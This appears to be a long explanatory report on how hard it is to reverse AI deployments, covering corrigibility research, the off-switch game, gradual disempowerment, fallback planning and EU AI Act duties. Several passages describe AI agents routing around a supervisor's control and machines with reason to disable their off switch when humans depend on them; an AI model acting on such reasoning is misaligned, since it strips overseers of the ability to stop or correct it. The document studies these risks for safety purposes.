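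Frimpong doubts that institutions would follow the protocol voluntarily, since they would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. An organization that documents its own failure also puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, so the volunteers would probably be those with the least to hide. Frimpong therefore wants regulators and large buyers to require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest disclosure, as in aviation.

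The Royal Commission into Robodebt made thousands of documents public, many of which the people suing the government hadn't had when they settled in 2021. The documents supported the claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared, and the second settlement was almost five times as large as the first. This is a reason to be careful with legal protection for officials who report faults. Sparing them punishment could help victims, but keeping their reports out of court could cost victims their compensation.

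### Is this just ordinary mess?

All discarded software leaves something behind. A firm that changes its accounting program keeps old invoices in an awkward format and a few habits that no longer make sense, but nobody avoids accounting programs for that reason. Much of what AI leaves behind is no worse. Most of the Pentagon's old summaries, for example, will matter less every month. Switching a system off is still worthwhile when some effects remain, because it prevents more harm of the same kind.

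Good logs can make it much easier to clean up what a system leaves behind. The Australian agency paid most of the refunds within about five months of starting, but finding the debts by hand had taken six months. Manthorpe thought reliable markers in the records would have made the search less laborious and less harmful.

How much a log helps depends on what went wrong. Suppose the hospital's tool read 200,000 scans and flagged 10,000 of them, and doctors later discover that it raised too many false alarms. With a log, they can re-read just the 10,000 flagged scans, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. Without one, they would have to re-read all 200,000, which takes about 33,000 hours. But if the tool missed tumours, the mistakes are among the 190,000 scans it marked as clear, and the log saves very little time. The log would help more if it also recorded the tool's confidence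 score for each scan.

The objection is right about most records and many routines. It is weaker for decisions about people, since a hospital can use its logs to identify everyone who had an unnecessary operation but can't reverse the surgery.

### When the old control stops working

If a system keeps changing after people start using it, removing the part that first produced an effect may not end the effect. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) argues this about groups of AI agents that share memory, delegate tasks and repair each other's failures.

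They illustrate this with an imaginary delivery system. Planner agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every trip needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Then the checkers start saving verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed relays. Deliveries speed up and nothing looks wrong. The next time the supervisor closes a region, every agent acts within its role, but a checker sends a dispatcher a saved route through a repaired relay, and vehicles keep going in.

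Fresh routes created the ability to deliver to the region, but stored routes and repaired relays now sustain it. Han and Boyle recommend acting on whatever *permits* the effect, rather than on what created it. In the example, this is a gate that blocks any vehicle without a current authorization for that region. The checkers can keep their old routes, which are useless without the authorization. The supervisor has to install and test the gate before the old control fails, and check that no vehicle can bypass it.

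They define this more exactly. At any point in the system's history, *h*, the supervisor has some set of available interventions. An intervention *J* is good enough if it meets two conditions:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still happens, allowing for how the agents might adapt, and ε is the highest risk the supervisor will tolerate. Service is how much useful work continues, and u is the minimum acceptable amount. The system stays reversible as long as at least one available intervention keeps risk at or below ε and service at or above u.

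Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisor accepts a risk of at most 1% and wants at least 90% of other deliveries to continue. Withholding routes might at first carry a 0.5% risk and preserve 97% of deliveries, which meets both conditions. Once the agents have learned to reuse routes, the risk might be 40%, and the control fails even though the supervisor can still operate it. A gate with a 0.5% risk that preserves 95% of deliveries would pass. Shutting everything down removes the risk but fails the delivery requirement because it stops all deliveries.

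As that last option shows, such a system can still be stopped. Cutting the power would keep vehicles out of the closed region, but it would also stop every other delivery. Han and Boyle present a research agenda rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often real agents get around a control in this way. The example is still plausible because agents could do this just by saving their work and fixing broken connections, without any intent to rebel.

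### Models with published weights

Han and Boyle note that control is hardest when agents span several organizations and no administrator controls every copy. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, creates the same difficulty even without a network of agents. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without contacting its maker, so the maker has nothing to switch off. People can also alter their copies and pass them on under other names. An expiry date built into the software wouldn't help much, because whoever runs the software can usually remove it.

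The maker can still stop offering the file, ask the websites that host copies to take them down, and warn users about the fault. It can release a corrected version attractive enough that people switch. If the licence allows, it can take legal action against businesses that keep using the old version, although some common open licences are irrevocable. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which are easier to find than someone with a copy at home.

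Whether deleting most copies of a model is enough depends on the danger it poses. Suppose people have downloaded 100,000 copies and the maker persuades users to delete 99% of them. If the model gives poor medical advice, this is an excellent result. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, the remaining 1,000 copies may be nearly as dangerous as the original 100,000, because a single copy is enough to provide that help.

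Publishing a model's weights also protects its users, because nobody can then withdraw the model from all of them. A government order cut off every Fable user in one evening, which couldn't have happened if the weights had been published. People attached to GPT-4o could have kept it if OpenAI had published its weights, and a hospital that depends on a published model can keep running it after the developer goes bankrupt. A developer can't offer this protection and also keep the power to withdraw the model, so it has to choose before it publishes.

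## Corrigibility: why a system that accepts shutdown may still be left running

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, provided the model doesn't interfere. Researchers have studied this condition, called corrigibility, for more than a decade, and it matters a great deal for very capable systems. But accounts of the Pentagon's seven-month withdrawal don't mention Claude resisting, so there must be other reasons why people find it hard to stop a system that accepts shutdown.

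### What corrigibility asks of a machine

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They require at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
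4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and it creates new systems only if they are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding a machine for shutting down whenever someone presses a button can go wrong in two ways. If the reward is too small, the machine does better by preventing people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. In their simple example, the machine is indifferent to the button only if the reward exactly matches what it could achieve by carrying on. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates their definition of corrigibility, starting with an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses the button.

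"Corrigibility" (2015) described existing AI systems as easy to correct, since "one can simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". That was a fair description of the software. But the paper's criteria for a corrigible system all concern the machine, not the people who have arranged their work around it. The software behind Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, could hardly have resisted shutdown, but the government still ran it for more than four years.

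### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take a different approach. (Stuart Russell is one of the authors.) Their machine has the goal of doing what is best for a particular person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The game has three steps:

1. The machine considers an action worth *u* to the human. If the action helps, *u* is positive, and if it does harm, *u* is negative. The human knows *u*, while the machine knows only how likely each value is.
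2. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait.
3. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching it off is worth 0.

Suppose *u* is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. The average result is 0 if the machine acts at once, and also 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, the human allows the half of actions that help, which average 50, and stops the rest, which then count as 0. The average result is 25, so the machine serves the human best by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

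Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative and strictly more whenever the machine thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. A machine that is certain the action will help gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance that the human will stop it by mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

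Whether a machine should accept shutdown depends heavily on the human's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first sends the machine a signal about their preferences. If the human is fully rational, the machine never disables its off switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even that may not be enough. Designers can't solve this by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want isn't very useful to them.

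Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagine a machine that is built to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants would do this better. It would try to learn more about the drugs, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine treats a shutdown as evidence about what the human wants. That is a strong assumption, and the game also makes the human's decision the machine's only source of such evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

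### Adding a stopping cost

In the game, shutdown is worth 0, as if switching the machine off put the human back where they would have been without it. That assumption suits a machine nobody relies on. With embedded AI, stopping can leave people worse off than if they had never had the system, because they have lost skills or staff, or rebuilt their procedures around it. The game becomes more realistic if shutdown is worth −*c*, where *c* is how much worse off stopping leaves them. This extension and the figures below are not from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

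The human now compares *u* with −*c* and stops the machine only if *u* is below −*c*. With *u* still equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100, the results are as follows:

| Stopping cost *c* | Share of actions the human stops | Share that run although harmful | Average result if the machine waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 25 |
| 40 | 30% | 20% | 9 |
| 80 | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 0 |

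When stopping causes a loss of 40, the human allows every action with *u* between −40 and 0. For example, the human allows an action that does 30 units of harm because stopping it would be worse. The machine is equally corrigible in every row, since it always announces its plan, waits, and accepts the answer, but in the last row nobody ever switches it off.

If stopping the machine causes a loss of 40 units instead of 0, the average result falls by 16. Harmful actions that go ahead account for 4 of those units, since they make up 20% of cases and do 20 units of harm on average. The other 12 come from the 30% of cases in which the human stops the machine and loses 40. A regulator who counts only the harmful systems still running would therefore miss most of the damage.

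If stopping the machine causes a loss, the machine can also have a reason to resist. Suppose the human sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, and is equally likely to do so whatever the stakes. If stopping causes no loss, the machine does best by waiting for the human to choose, as long as the human is wrong less than half the time. If stopping causes a loss of 40, waiting is worth 9 on average when the human chooses correctly and −49 when they don't, so the machine should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 16% of the time. That limit is probably too low for real people, who make most of their mistakes when the options are nearly equal. But the trend is worrying, because a machine built to protect people has less reason to defer to them the more they depend on it.

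### What makes a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut, who briefed British foreign ministry officials on whether dangerous AI could just be unplugged, later listed six properties that make a system hard to shut down:

- Rapidity: it gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people don't notice its growing power or harmful effects until too late.
- Robustness: it has backups, so no single failure stops it.
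- Dependence: other things that people value rely on it, so stopping it does collateral damage.
- Defense: weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection can defeat or deter attempts to stop it.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, so there is more and more to stop.

Most of these properties are worrying mainly in a system that is very capable or resists shutdown. Rapidity requires abilities that grow very quickly. A system would need considerable skill to hide its aims, defend itself or spread between computers, although people can do some of this for it, for example by copying a model with published weights. Robustness is more ordinary, since engineers add backups to any important service, but an owner who controls the backups can switch them off too.

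People can come to depend on a system that isn't very capable and doesn't resist shutdown. The recalled Philips breathing machines mostly blew air through a mask, but some patients couldn't safely stop using them. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of the six to make AI hard to unplug in practice. He thought emotional dependence might matter as much as economic dependence, which fits what happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

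*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal authority to stop a system, and physical access to it, yet find the system harder and harder to stop because there is no workable alternative. The paper also distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue without it. In its analysis, practical control depends on whether people can observe the process, locate it, isolate its parts and get authority to act, and on how much relies on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. Corrigibility helps people isolate the parts, and perhaps observe them, but it does not change how much people rely on the system.

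### Corrigible institutions

Someone also has to decide to shut the system down. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that if superintelligent systems ever hold public authority, the technical ability to shut them down won't be enough. An identifiable human institution must also have the authority to override them and the abilities it needs to use that authority. Some hospitals might already fail this test. If only the maker of a scan-reading tool can tell whether it is working properly, the hospital's managers have the authority to stop it but can't tell independently when they should.

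Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, calls the institutional counterpart of corrigibility "authoritative corrigibility". It is an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. An institution that has it provides:

- a way to record relevant evidence;
- access to someone with responsibility for the system;
- a reasoned response that others can review;
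- the practical power to carry out what the response requires.

Tran describes two imaginary hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way to keep the service going without it. In the second, changing systems would be technically easy, but nobody has to consider complaints. In terms of the off-switch game, the stopping cost is high in the first hospital and low in the second, where nobody compares it with the harm.

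Robodebt seems to have failed differently. If officials knew that the scheme was unlawful, as the Royal Commission's documents suggest, the evidence had already reached people who could act on it. Tran treats this as a separate kind of failure and judges it by whether the officials recorded their reasons for doing nothing and whether anyone could review those reasons.

Showing that an institution has authoritative corrigibility is harder than showing that it has an oversight committee, because a committee is only a possible route to correction. Tran asks for a record that traces a particular concern to an identified decision-maker and, where the concern was justified, to a change in practice. For example, if a radiologist reported that the reading tool misses small tumours in patients with scarred lungs, the hospital's files would show who received the report, what they checked, why they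 decided to stop using the tool for those patients, and when the change took effect.

Even a dramatic change may not show that an institution responds to evidence about a system. Tran points out that an institution may drop a system because of a price rise or a budget cut, without having learned anything about whether it works. The Pentagon gave up Claude in a dispute over contract terms, which shows that it could carry out a decision, but not that it would have responded to evidence of the model's errors. But a decision to keep a system can be good evidence that an institution would respond to errors, if the institution records its reasons and safeguards and can still change its mind.

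A lack of complaints isn't reassuring either, because staff may worry about their jobs and trade secrecy can stop outsiders from inspecting a system. Tran cites research on companies' AI ethics staff, who may recognize a risk but have no power over the decision, and may suffer personally for raising it.

Tran's idea comes from a review of 72 sources and has not been tested much. The review compares the United States, China and France, and finds that the available national indicators barely measure correction or the ability to exit. Nobody yet knows whether institutions with all four features withdraw harmful systems sooner.

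### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem from single institutions to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and about 60% of US economic output goes to pay for human work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments can prosper while neglecting people. People will then also have lost much of their power to object, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' work.

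Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Each system could be perfectly corrigible, but stopping them all would still become increasingly disruptive, and the people harmed would have less and less say over whether the systems were stopped.

Turning AI off may start to become harder even before it can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills they think AI will soon take over. For example, medical students who expect software to read scans will choose other specialties, leaving hospitals with fewer radiologists to fall back on if the software works badly.

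They also doubt that laws limiting AI would last. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the more benefits are lost, the more companies gain by getting around the law. A country that limits AI may also fall behind others that don't. They therefore expect such laws to serve mostly as stopgaps.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds the economic argument unconvincing. People would still own the companies and the computers, so the income from AI would go to them, and governments could tax it. The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on AI with the wrong goals or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. They put the chance of *everyone* losing power to well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of those other outcomes. This is a reasonable criticism of the paper's most extreme conclusion.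 But if a few owners keep all the power, only they can order a shutdown, and most of the people who might want one won't be among them.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond. That is the most important objection for reversibility, but while society waits, the difficulty of stopping may grow faster than the evidence of harm, as it may for a hospital trialing a new tool.

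Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper describes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who fight back. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have staged hunger strikes or tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička therefore expects the path to differ between countries and perhaps reverse. That could help with reversal, since a country that adopts AI slowly would still have people who know how to work without it. Jedlička also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, as an example of resistance to new machines, but their direct impact was short-lived. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI because their jobs and businesses depend on it. This group would be large if stopping AI would be very disruptive.

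In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, one reader argues that corrigible AI could solve the problem because it works as an extension of its user, much as artificial legs do. One of the paper's authors replies that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, these might not solve collective problems such as an arms race, though he isn't certain. An off switch has the same limit, because any state in an arms race could switch off its own military AI, but a state that did so alone would be in danger from the others.

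Another critic, in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks complete disempowerment is unlikely because the world has some protective features, but agrees that these would be hard to regain once lost. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest on this narrower point. They give good reasons to think that a society could find it very hard to give up AI even if every system accepted shutdown, though they haven't shown that humanity is likely to lose all its influence.

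### When leaving it running is the right choice

If shutting down a system would do a lot of harm, that may just mean the system is valuable. A city that lost its electricity would be in serious trouble within days, but hardly anyone concludes that it should never have been connected. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar case for AI, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions over to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake".

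This is partly right. In the extended off-switch game, a human who allows an action with *u* = −30 when stopping it would mean a loss of 40 is making the best choice available. If the system is that harmful, the mistake was adopting it or letting the loss from stopping grow, and switching it off now would make things worse.

The loss from stopping a system is *u* + *c*, where *u* is the system's value compared with never having had it and *c* is the harm done by removing it. A large loss therefore doesn't show that the system is good. Suppose two hospitals use a scan-reading tool, and each would lose 60 by stopping. At the first, the tool is worth 50 and removing it would do 10 units of harm. At the second, the tool does 20 units of harm, but removing it would do 80 because the hospital has lost so many radiologists. Staff at both would protest equally hard if the tool were taken away, and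 both hospitals do better by keeping it for now, but only the first is better off for having adopted it. To tell which situation they are in, managers would have to compare their hospital with similar ones that never used the tool.

The second hospital's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the tool does 20 units of harm every year and stopping would do 80 units only once, then after four years keeping the tool has done as much harm as stopping would have. A manager who has to balance the current year's budget could reasonably decide each year to keep the tool, and the hospital would never stop using it.

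Shutting a system down may also hurt whoever controls the switch much more than it hurts society as a whole. Suppose a company would lose 40 by shutting its system down, but rivals would pick up most of its business, so society as a whole would lose only 10. Even if the company takes full account of the harm its system does, it will allow actions with *u* between −40 and −10. Those make up 15% of all actions, and stopping them would be better for society.

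The case for keeping a system is strongest when people can check that it still works. Rost notes that legislatures can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Legislatures might be unable to monitor or judge an AI system far more capable than its overseers. A patient with Parkinson's disease may depend completely on a brain stimulator, but both patient and doctor can see whether the tremor has returned. A government that let an AI system run its economy might depend on it just as heavily, but be unable to tell whether a different policy would have worked better.

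## Exit options: what they are worth and how they are prepared

A hospital that would lose 80 units by giving up its scan-reading tool could reduce that loss by keeping more radiologists or having a rival tool ready. Preparations like these create an exit option, a usable way of ending reliance on a system. They cost money every year, even though they aren't needed in most years.

### The value of being able to turn back

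Economists worked out the basic argument in the 1970s while thinking about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, considered decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose a government may dam a valley but doesn't know how much people will value the valley in 20 years. It can wait and still build the dam later, but if it builds now and then learns that people wanted the valley, it can't bring the valley back. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

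Applied directly to AI, this is an argument for adopting it later, provided that information arrives while people wait. But a hospital learns most about a scan-reading tool by using it, so it may do better to adopt the tool and stay able to work without it, which lets it learn without committing.

The off-switch game with a stopping cost, *c*, puts a number on this. If the system's value, *u*, is again equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100, the average result is:

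25 − c/2 + c²/400

When stopping costs nothing, the average is 25. The second term subtracts the average stopping cost if people still stopped half of all systems at a cost of *c* each. The third adds part of that back because people instead leave the mildly harmful systems running. The formula gives 9 when *c* is 40 and 21.16 when *c* is 8. A fallback that cuts the stopping cost from 40 to 8 is therefore worth up to 12.16 per decision, minus the cost of keeping it ready.

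Most of that value, 9.6 of the 12.16, comes from withdrawals that would have happened anyway. These make up 30% of cases, and the fallback saves people 32 in each. The other 2.56 comes from stopping harmful systems that people would have left running without the fallback.

The formula also implies that slightly reducing the stopping cost *c* does little for a deeply embedded system. Cutting *c* from 100 to 90 adds only 0.25 to the average result, while cutting it from 10 to 0 adds 4.75, because when *c* is high, stopping is rarely worthwhile even after a small reduction. That is a reason to prepare early, before the stopping cost has risen.

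The example overstates the value of a fallback by treating a system as equally likely to help or harm, when hospitals choose tools they expect to work. If *u* could be anything from −20 to 180, the same fallback would be worth only 0.36. But the example also leaves out withdrawals that the hospital didn't choose. The fallback saves 32 if the supplier fails or a government orders the tool off the market, so a 5% chance that one of these happens adds about 1.6 to its value. A fallback for a tool that probably works is therefore mainly insurance against losing the tool.

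The person in charge also knows *u* exactly, which no hospital manager does. Allowing for uncertainty about *u* probably makes a fallback more valuable, because a manager who stops a good tool by mistake loses less when there is a fallback.

### Preparing for the end of an implant's support

Saver and Saver want sponsors to decide before a trial begins which findings would justify ending support for an implant, such as a particular risk or too little benefit compared with existing treatments. The consent form would list these criteria, and neutral experts would review any decision to end support on those grounds. The plan should also cover a sale of the company, because a buyer may not feel bound by the seller's promises.

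Writing an exit plan takes little work, but there is little sign that researchers do it. Saver and Saver cite a review in which fewer than a fifth of published studies of deep brain stimulation gave information about how participants would leave the trial. Some of the other teams may have had plans they didn't publish, but other researchers can't compare or copy unpublished plans. The more serious objection is that a plan is hard to enforce, because an ethics board has little power once a trial is over and a bankrupt company can't keep its promises.

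Saver and Saver therefore want ethics boards to require a financial guarantee as well. Before the trial, the sponsor would have to post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate account, unless the board waived the requirement in writing. The money would still be available if the sponsor went bankrupt. The guarantee would also settle in advance who pays, which NeuroPace, hospitals and insurers were still disputing when the epilepsy implant's maker ran short of cash.

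The size of this burden depends on the number of users. If supporting one person cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), a fund earning 3% above inflation would need about $74,000 per person to last 20 years. For the 15 people in NeuroVista's trial of its seizure-warning implant, that comes to $1.1 million, under 2% of the $70 million the company spent. The burden looks heavier for a product already on sale, since adding $74,000 to the roughly $150,000 that Medicare paid for an Argus II would have raised the price by half.

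Money also can't buy a part that nobody makes, the help of a specialist who has moved on, or a device like Rita Leggett's that the company refuses to sell. A fund would work better if patients' doctors also had access to the designs and the software. Software firms have long arranged for a third party to hold a program's code and release it if the maker fails. This arrangement would have suited the cluster headache patients whose stimulators needed recalibrating, since they lacked software more than money.

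Common standards would make patients less dependent on one company. If every maker used the same battery, for example, a patient could get a new one from any of them, and a clinic in another city could fit it. Saver and Saver want the industry to develop such standards, which might also let an old implant work with newer equipment. But neural implants are at a much earlier stage than pacemakers, and a standard agreed too soon could tie everyone to a poor design. It would also have to cover much more than batteries, because an Argus II user with a standard battery would still have needed somebody to tune the electrodes.

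Saver and Saver's other proposals are cheaper. One is a compulsory public register of neural implants that lists every recall and report of harm. A register helps people decide whether to stop using an implant, as the failure rates of recalled heart leads did, but it doesn't make stopping any easier. A regulator would have to run it, since patients need it most after the maker has closed. Doctors would have to spend time reporting to it.

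They also want the FDA to require a short trial with a few participants before any large one. Fewer people would then come to depend on a device before its makers found out whether it worked, though this wouldn't help anyone leave.

### A weaker model or a second supplier

The closest equivalent to a hospital's backup generator is a weaker, better-understood AI model that receives customers' requests when the provider has to withdraw its main model. Someone has to adapt the instructions and check the output in advance, and customers need to know which tasks they shouldn't give it. Opus 4.8 was in effect such a fallback when Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026, although customers had to find out for themselves whether it was good enough for their work.

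Keeping an old model ready as a fallback means paying for computers and repeated testing. Providers may not want to pay, because much of the damage from a dangerous model that stays in use falls on people who aren't their customers. That is the main argument for making fallbacks compulsory, as backup power is for hospitals in many places. But the old model may have the same fault as the new one, especially if the provider trained both similarly. And some customers will have bought the new model for tasks the old one can't do.

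A second supplier gives better protection against a fault in one company's models, or against losing the company altogether. The Pentagon's technology chief came to favor this after the Department had relied on Claude alone. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for what an institution needs here, which is an alternative that remains feasible technically, contractually and organizationally. A second contract in a drawer covers only the contractual part. To leave a cloud provider, Tran explains, an essential service may have to:

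- rewrite its applications for a different interface
- transfer large amounts of data
- replace the services that check users' identities and monitor for faults
- rebuild any models it has adapted to its own needs
- retrain its staff

An institution can do much of this beforehand by running a small share of its real work through the second supplier all the time. It then pays for two sets of everything, at least on a small scale.

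Two suppliers are also less independent than they look. If each were unavailable 1% of the time and their failures were unrelated, they would be down together for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each one's downtime came from a shared cause, such as a data centre they both rent, that overlap would rise to about 18 hours a year.

### Practice without AI

An institution that wants to stop using AI for a task needs people who can still do the work. A weaker model or a second supplier doesn't meet that need. Park and colleagues use their model of skill and delegation to test a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. The results below are for an AI with 90% of an expert's ability, and a skill level of 1 means full capability.

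| Share of work without AI | Skill level that remains |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20% rule, one day a week without AI, and report that it preserves 92% more capability, but the figure it is compared with is very low. In the model, people who follow the rule still lose about 70% of full capability and end up well below 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. They need two days a week without AI to get above 0.5.

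They estimate that people would be about 20% less productive on days without AI, so a rule of one AI-free day in five would reduce productivity by 4% overall. The loss would vary a great deal between jobs. If work took 12 times as long without AI, as one US official's comparison of home and office might suggest, the same rule would reduce total output by about 18%.

The numbers deserve little weight because the model's forgetting rates come from weak data. The general idea has better support, and aviation already uses it. As Park and colleagues note, the US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more when their workload is low. Those periods are a safe time to practise, but pilots then mostly practise the manual skills they tend to keep anyway. For the same reason, a hospital's day without AI should include some difficult scans.

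Another of the paper's results suggests that technical fallbacks can conflict with keeping staff in practice. In the model, people stay more capable when the AI often breaks down, because each failure makes them practise. Their skill level settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. This is not a reason to buy an unreliable tool. But a second supplier that takes over instantly removes the interruptions that make staff practise, so an institution with good technical fallbacks needs to schedule more work without AI.

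Practice keeps individuals capable, but an institution needs a drill to test whether it can manage as a whole. A hospital might aim to run for 72 hours without its scan-reading tool. It would first have to decide what should trigger a shutdown (perhaps the tool flagging twice as many scans as usual), who on the night shift can order one without ringing a manager, and which scans the radiologists should read first.

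A hospital can use simple arithmetic to find some of the problems before it switches the tool off. Suppose 400 scans arrive each day, and each of five radiologists can read 80 a day with the tool and 50 without it. During a three-day shutdown they would read 250 a day and end with 450 unread scans. If only 100 scans a day are urgent, the team can still read all of those on the day they arrive. But once the tool is back, the team can read only as many scans as arrive each day, so it will never clear the backlog without overtime. The hospital should therefore plan for the weeks after the shutdown as well as the shutdown itself. It might also run the restored tool alongside the radiologists for a while before relying on it again.

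### A plan on paper and a tested exit

An exit plan that nobody has tested may be worth as little as Second Sight's promise to keep supporting its Argus II retinal implant, which the company did not keep. People who trust such a plan can end up worse off than people who know they have none.

In the earlier example, suppose a hospital believes its fallback has cut the stopping cost from 40 to 8, but the fallback fails when needed.

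| | No fallback, and the hospital knows it | Fallback that works | Fallback that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping cost the hospital expects | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Actual stopping cost | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Share of cases in which it stops | 30% | 46% | 46% |
| Average result | 9 | 21.16 | 6.44 |

With the false fallback, the hospital stops too readily and takes the full loss each time. But even a hospital that trusts its plan completely is better off with an imperfect plan than with none, provided the plan works more than about 17% of the time.

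Testing a fallback helps, but nearly all the benefit comes from repairing what the test finds broken. Suppose the hospital knows only that its fallback has an even chance of working. The best it can do is treat the stopping cost as 24, which gives an average result of 14.44. A test that only shows whether the fallback works raises the average to 15.08. If the hospital can also repair whatever is broken, the average rises to 21.16.

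Published results of such tests are scarce. The Norwegian colonoscopy study is one of the better examples, although the researchers weren't testing an exit plan and the hospitals still had all their doctors. The Fable shutdown tested the fallbacks of many companies at once, but nobody seems to have measured how well they worked. An institution that has tested its exit should be able to produce a dated record of how long the switch took, how many errors people made, which staff took part and what it fixed afterwards.

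Some software engineers test much more aggressively. Netflix wrote a program that randomly switches off its own servers during working hours, so that engineers find weaknesses while they are at their desks. A hospital can't put patients at risk like that, but it can work up to a realistic test. Radiologists could start by re-reading last month's scans without the tool and comparing the results. The hospital could then turn the tool off on a quiet morning, and later for a whole day without warning most of the staff.

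### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act's main duties to stop or correct AI concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits and those in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its guide to the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard or reverse any of its outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, if the provider, usually the company that developed the system, has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate.

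Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them, as the text on EUR-Lex, its legal database, sets out:

- 2 December 2027: the duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as benefit decisions.
- 2 August 2028: they begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

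Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a private hospital's scan-reading tool goes on sale before August 2028 and stays much the same, the stop-button duty may never apply to it. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it covers the systems people have had the longest to arrange their work around.

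Regulators received their own powers earlier, on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The European Commission's *Article 82* describes a power to require corrective measures for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a company has built a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can also order corrections. The penalty for ignoring such an order is up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to EUR-Lex. Until the high-risk duties begin, though, few rules apply to high-risk systems, so national authorities will probably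 use Article 79 mostly against banned practices and missing disclosures.

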